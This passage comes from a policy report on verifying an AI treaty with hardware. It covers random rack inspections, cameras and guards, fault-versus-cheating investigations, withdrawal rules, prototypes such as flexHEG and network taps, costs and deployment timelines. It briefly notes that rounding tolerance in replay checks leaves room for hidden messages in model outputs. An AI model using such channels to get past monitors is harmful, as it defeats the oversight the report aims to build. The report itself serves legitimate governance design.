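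Spare accelerators would reduce the number of repairs, but a rack would need many. If failures are independent, it would need 7 spares at the lowest failure rate in the table, and 19 at the highest, to have a 95% chance of not running out within a year. This is 10–26% more accelerators, far above the 1–2% added cost that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would tolerate.

It would be cheaper to leave failed accelerators in place and open each rack every three months. Software can often work around the failed accelerators. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures during one large training deployment, 89 of them resolved automatically. At the highest failure rate in the table, an average of 1.6 of the 72 accelerators in a rack would be out of service, or about 2%. If each failure disabled a whole tray of four, the loss would be about 9%.

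### How many racks to inspect

Inspecting every rack in detail would take too long. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Suppose a site has N racks, the prover has tampered with D of them, and inspectors choose n at random. The chance that they miss all the tampered racks is

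C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the prover has tampered with 10 of 1,000 racks, inspecting 260 gives about a 5% chance of missing all ten, and so a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This assumes that inspectors always spot tampering. If they miss it half the time, the chance of finding at least one tampered rack falls to about 75%, and they would need to inspect about 520 racks to bring it back to 95%.

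A prover can reduce its risk of being caught by tampering with fewer racks, but the forbidden work then takes longer. The table shows this tradeoff for a training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's Rubin racks. It assumes each accelerator runs at its peak speed of 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second, though real training is slower.

| Tampered racks out of 1,000 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to complete the training run |
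|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 258 | 92 days |
| 50 | 57 | 18 days |
| 100 | 29 | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | 22 hours |

In every row, three or four random inspections a day would probably find a tampered rack before the run finished. Inspectors would already be on site for up to 35 repairs a day, but those visits cannot replace random inspections because the prover can influence which racks need repair.

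### How often to inspect

Finding the tampering on the last day of the run would be too late. The parties need time to establish what happened and respond. If a serious violation takes T days, settling the facts takes d days and an effective response takes r days, the longest safe interval between rounds of inspections is

T − d − r

For ten tampered Rubin racks, T is 92 days. If the investigation and the response each take 30 days, inspectors have to complete a round every 32 days, or about eight racks a day. The visits should be unannounced, since a prover that knows the schedule could tamper with a rack just after one visit and repair the seals before the next.

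The IAEA uses similar reasoning for nuclear material. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

For 100 tampered racks, the formula gives a negative number, so no schedule of visits would be frequent enough. The draft agreement, which is stricter, has the same problem even with few racks. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and ten Rubin racks at peak speed could reach that limit in 22 hours.

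Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations several times faster typically raises the cost by about the same factor. They add that saving a few hours may not be worthwhile if political deliberation takes days.

### What cameras and guards add

Cameras can record tampering as it happens, so the verifier does not have to wait for an inspector to find traces of it. Each side could point its own camera at the same racks. In Cankaya's plan, the verifier's sensors would send nothing out of the building except an alarm, to protect the prover's secrets. Inspectors would check random samples of the sensors to confirm they still work.

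The parties also have to agree on who keeps the recordings. In February 2021, Iran stopped sharing recordings from some IAEA cameras and kept them itself. In June 2022, it had 27 cameras removed. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and inspectors could not later fully reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. An AI treaty could avoid some of this risk by letting the verifier's staff watch the cameras live on site.

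Unlike cameras, guards can intervene. In a mixed team, each side's guards also watch the other's, so an attacker would have to bribe or deceive people from both sides. Keeping two guards from each side on duty around the clock would take about 20 people per site. Inspectors have lived on a rival's territory for long periods before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah, an arrangement that lasted 13 years.

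Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also calls for continuous verification of AI in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and says it should be independent and jointly designed. He writes that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, but cautions that arms control offers only limited guidance because AI models are opaque and change quickly.

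### Telling a fault from cheating

Even with these precautions, some replays will not match the records. Accelerators occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six interruptions during the 54-day Llama 3 run, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. At Meta's rate, a site with 1,000 racks would have a case about every two days, not counting undetected ones.

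Repeating the computation on other machines can narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If several machines produce matching results that differ from the record, the error probably occurred in the original run or its records. Inspectors can then test the original machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a test in which a machine repeats training steps on the same data. A healthy machine produces an equivalent result each time, so a different result indicates a fault.

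A fault does not prove that the prover is innocent, because the prover could keep a defective accelerator and blame it for altered results. But a fault caused by a stray particle may never recur, which leaves an honest prover with no evidence.

The number of mismatches can also help in deciding whether to investigate. Suppose testing before the treaty shows that faults cause an average of two mismatches a month. If faults are independent, three or more mismatches will occur in about one month in three, but ten or more in only about one in 20,000. Ten mismatches would justify an investigation, though a faulty software update could also explain them.

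Cankaya wants the parties to agree on an investigation procedure that always attributes a mismatch to either error or malice. This is probably too ambitious, because some faults leave nothing to examine. The procedure also needs a rule for unresolved cases.

### From a retest to a political decision

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for an explanation, then investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely. If necessary, it asks for more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. The table presents these steps as a timetable. The deadlines for the prover's reply come from the draft agreement, and the others are illustrative.

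| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | 24 hours | Both sides repeat the computation or recheck the seal |
| Prover's reply | 36 hours to acknowledge the concern, 5 days to explain it | The prover provides its logs and repair records |
| Joint examination | Day 14 | Both sides open the rack together and test its parts |
| Technical finding | Day 21 | A joint commission finds a fault, finds tampering or declares the case unresolved |
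| Political decision | Day 30 | Governments choose between closing the case, extra inspections and penalties |

Until the joint examination, the rack should stay sealed and switched off to preserve the evidence. If a rack costs $4 million and lasts three years, a 30-day shutdown wastes about $110,000 of its value. Shutting down 1,000 racks for that long would waste about $110 million, so the parties would want to limit the shutdown to suspicious racks.

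If a case remains unresolved, the verifier could inspect the site more often for a few months. Baker and colleagues also suggest penalties that are partial or apply with some probability. Without such responses, a state could build up a serious violation from many small incidents, each of which might have been a fault.

The joint commission has precedents in arms control, such as the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission and the 1991 START treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Both let diplomats and technical experts discuss problems in private. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study that recommends such bodies for "dealing promptly and objectively with any ambiguities, misunderstandings or technical violations".

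These commissions cannot force a state to cooperate. In 2013, the United States raised concerns about a new Russian missile, and the INF commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. In November 2022, Russia called off a meeting of the equivalent commission for New START, a later nuclear treaty, and three months later suspended its participation.

If the prover's explanation is not convincing, the verifier may want to visit a site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

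The draft agreement would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which might make them seem more routine. The inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But an Executive Council would have to make that decision by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections would not carry over directly to a council of two. The agreement could instead let each side order a limited number of inspections without the other's consent.

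### When a party withdraws

In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The following month, it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had already served the rest during an attempt to withdraw in 1993. The seals and cameras revealed the breach almost at once, but they could not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

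The draft agreement is meant to prevent something similar with accelerators. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, it would have to transfer its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to a site approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. The draft acknowledges that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms of earlier treaties.

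The parties would also have to divide up the monitoring equipment. If a processor supplied by the verifier had handled the prover's data, the prover would want to watch it being destroyed. The prover would keep its own archive, and the verifier could keep the hashes as evidence for any later dispute about past work.

A state that is leaving to race ahead has little reason to follow these rules. Even if it gave 12 months' notice, 1,000 Rubin racks could complete a run of 10^26 operations on the first day of that period. A safer rule would require the state to switch off its accelerators as soon as it gives notice, and to let inspectors confirm this with power meters while the parties arrange to remove the accelerators.

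If the state refuses, the draft agreement permits the others to sabotage or attack its AI hardware as a last resort. It also mentions a less violent option, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches so that each country can permanently disable the other's clusters. Without such a switch, a departing state could keep using the racks on its own territory but would risk losing any it had placed abroad.

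## Prototypes, cost and time to deploy

As of late 2026, work on hardware for checking an AI treaty consists of a few pilots, laboratory tests of individual parts and a software simulation. None of these is a complete module that two distrustful parties have tried to use to check each other.

### What engineers have built

The flexHEG memo of August 2024 predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025 there was at least a partial one. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use at high resolution, as an example of a component that engineers can add outside an existing accelerator. Such a device can monitor an accelerator but cannot act as an interlock, which they list as future work along with the enclosure and the automatic checking of compute graphs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG's certificates as technically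 plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Work on taps and replay has since moved into real server racks. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* responds to that request and describes two projects.

Amodo's own project is a pilot replay system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It combines network taps with DiFR, the method that checks a model's answers while allowing for rounding differences. The taps and the replay method have mostly developed separately, so combining them would be a step forward. But Amodo was still building the system when it wrote the post, and gave no results. DiFR's tolerance for rounding also leaves room for hidden messages, which even a successful pilot would not rule out unless Amodo added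 exact replay. A pilot on one rack also cannot test how taps would affect the links between thousands of accelerators.

In the other project, the startup Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Its independence matters because designers tend to overlook flaws in their own work. The post gives no results from this project either, and even if the red team fails to break the system, a state might still succeed.

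The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts a newer effort, the Hardware AI Governance Lab, which plans to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then into early prototypes. Its research affiliates include Petrie and Cankaya, who disagree about whether rivals could share a trusted processor. The lab expected to release its first "hardware governance design profile", which would be a design rather than a working device, in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. In May 2026 its website still described the profile as forthcoming, and it is unclear whether the lab has released it since.

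The Secure Gateway Device so far exists only as a simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. They propose one server for the prover, one for the verifier and a tap built from a configurable chip. They consider this setup almost fully representative of a large site, because scaling up mostly means adding more of the same hardware.

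A single chip that costs about $4,000 could plausibly hash all the data leaving a large AI cluster. An example cluster of 100,000 accelerators sends out about 320 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second while using 13% of the chip.

It is less clear whether the active warden would have enough capacity, because it has to track every open connection. Cankaya and colleagues cite NetWarden's capacity of 200,000 connections as more than enough. But a cluster that produces 200 million tokens per second, at 10 to 100 tokens per second for each answer, has 2 to 20 million answers in progress at once. If each answer had its own connection, the wardens would need 10 to 100 times NetWarden's capacity. Engineers can probably solve this, since gateways can combine many answers on one connection and the design allows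 for many wardens, but a pilot with one server would not test it. Cankaya and colleagues expect physical security to become the main difficulty at full scale.

### What buyers might accept, and what the parts might cost

Petrie and Aarne guess that flexHEG could add 1–2% to the cost of a data centre in typical circumstances without becoming a significant burden. They raise this to 5% if operators need it to satisfy regulations and 20% if it has high-level political support. Cankaya expects in his working paper that political and commercial acceptance will require a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. His earlier research note sets a limit of 5% for taps alone, and again ideally below 1%.

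These figures are guesses about what people would pay, not measurements or forecasts of what a module will cost. For a site with 1,000 racks at $4 million each, 1% is $40 million and 20% is $800 million.

Estimates of the actual cost exist for several parts of a system based on taps.

| Part | Estimated cost | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the data centre | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost | Much more administrative traffic than expected |
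| Taps between groups of accelerators | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost | Amplifiers, if splitters weaken the light too much |
| One year of stored traffic | Under 1% of the data centre's cost | Backups and longer storage |
| Metal enclosures around pods | At most about 0.5% of the racks' price | Installation and guards |
| Three racks for the evaluation environment | About 0.3% of a 1,000-rack site | Extra security around those racks |

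The last row assumes that these racks cost the same as the others. The upper estimates add up to about 1.8% without the taps between accelerators and about 3.3% with them. The system would therefore easily meet Cankaya's 10% limit but might miss his 1% ideal. Storage offers the most room for savings, because Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could reduce their deliberately high estimate of data volume by several orders of magnitude.

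These totals come from component prices and assumptions about traffic, and no installed system has confirmed them. Some inputs to cost estimates are measurements, such as Meta's failure rates and the hashing speeds from Amodo's memory-wipe test. The totals also leave out wages, research and lost computing time, which could matter more than the equipment.

For flexHEG, repairs may be the largest cost. The spare accelerators needed to keep a rack sealed for a year would exceed the 5% target and might exceed the 20% target. Opening the racks every three months could keep the loss close to the target for ordinary use. But the encryption hardware and the guarantee processor would add to that loss, so flexHEG probably needs regulation or strong political support.

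### How long each plan would take

The slowest option is to build the guarantee processor into new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, which they calculated by adding two periods:

- **Design and manufacture, 1–4 years.** This is a rough estimate of the time needed to change all the leading accelerator designs. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but some sources put a major change at about three years.
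- **Replacement of older chips, 2.7–3.9 years.** This figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of how long an old generation remains useful for frontier development after a new one launches.

The estimate for the second period depends on rapid growth in computing power. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the chips without one would fall to about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. A large owner could still use them. If growth slowed, their share would shrink more slowly and the estimated period would be longer.

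Petrie and Aarne, who published their estimate in April 2025, count from when a manufacturer begins serious work. If one had started that month, the process would have ended between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. If one starts in December 2026, it would end between August 2030 and late 2034.

Retrofitting avoids the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million, run by an organisation other than the chipmaker. It would develop a tamper-evident enclosure (2–10 person-years), a guarantee processor (12–44), a way to record and check compute graphs (about 24) and automatic checks of the rules (14 or more). The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, plus the work of combining the parts. If the result fits easily into existing servers, they think deployment could take 2–4 years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers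 to include the result in new products.

Cankaya wants deployment within weeks or months. He presents this as a design requirement, so he rules out new chips and prefers parts that suppliers can already make in volume. Comparing his figure directly with the 7.9-year estimate is misleading because the two cover different stages of the work.

| Plan | Estimate | When the clock starts | When it stops |
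|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | A manufacturer begins work | Older chips no longer matter for frontier development |
| Metering inside new chips | 5.5–8 years | Leading chip firms begin development | Most relevant chips have it |
| Retrofitted flexHEG | 2–4 years | A major project begins | Deployment on leading accelerators |
| One simpler version of flexHEG | Under 2 years | Design begins | Testing ends, before retrofitting |
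| Taps and replay | Weeks or months | The parties decide to install equipment | The equipment is in place |

The second row combines two figures that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites from earlier work, 18 months to 4 years for development and then 4 years for the chips to spread. The fourth row comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Cankaya's schedule leaves out the research that has to come first, such as building a warden without software and designing a secure alarm channel. Taps on copper cables would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start, according to Cankaya's research note. Once such problems are solved, installing taps at the edge of a data centre within weeks or months is a reasonable goal, but nobody has demonstrated it.

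### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might still use the hardware in them after 2030. Missing the target would mean retrofitting many of those sites or waiting for their chips to become obsolete.

Even their fastest estimate put integrated hardware around the end of 2028, too late for that date. A retrofit could have arrived in 2027 only if a large project had started almost immediately and gone well. Petrie and colleagues hoped that commercial demand for protecting AI models, together with US export controls, would drive development of key components. This may still happen, but flexHEG's low readiness rating in April 2026 makes the target look out of reach. Smaller pilots in 2027 are much more plausible.

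### Why the feasibility ratings disagree

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or production system. "Near-term" ones need more engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas with no working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas that nobody has a clear way to build. The paper rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", and FlexHEG's verifiable claims and metering inside the chip as "requires R&D". It does not rate network taps or enclosures separately, so the table compares its ratings with more specific assessments.

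| Device | More hopeful assessment | More cautious assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: one version designed and tested in under two years | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: requires R&D |
| Network tap | Cankaya: likely viable, using technology that already exists | Cankaya and colleagues: a conceptual design that still needs testing |
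| Enclosure | Petrie and Aarne: a basic tamper-evident version within 1–3 years | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: several years to reach high physical security |

The assessments of the guarantee processor conflict less than they seem to, because engineers could finish a device in two years even if it has no prototype today. The less favorable paper rates publicly documented work and takes the lower rating when its sources disagree. The more favorable one, from November 2024, estimates what a dedicated effort could achieve with one version of the design.

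For taps, the difference is between the parts, which are already in commercial use, and the complete arrangement, which nobody has tested between rivals.

The ratings for enclosures depend on the attacker. Existing methods could produce a basic tamper-evident enclosure, but a tamper-responsive one that withstands attacks by a state is much harder to build. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether it is possible. TamperSec's commercial work has not settled whether it is.

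Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than any of these assessments because they rate a whole system of control. They think a combination of inspectors, cameras, measurements inside and outside the chip, and replay is technically sufficient to stop violations at monitored sites. They leave open whether external methods could cover every kind of chip. Their conclusion holds even if some devices fail, because a monitored shutdown remains as a fallback. This is a sound argument for the feasibility of a treaty, but it is little evidence of whether a module could let the accelerators keep working.

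Giving inspectors access can also make up for immature technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the approaches it covers need years of research, but it also finds grounds for hope because inspectors could do much of the work if governments let them in. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to start with inspectors, cameras and seals at known sites, and add taps and replay as engineers finished testing them.

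Waiting for better devices is also risky. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that rules for new chips are practical only while a few companies make all the advanced ones. If China or others build competitive factories during the years it takes to develop the devices, the parties will have to persuade more manufacturers and cover more designs.
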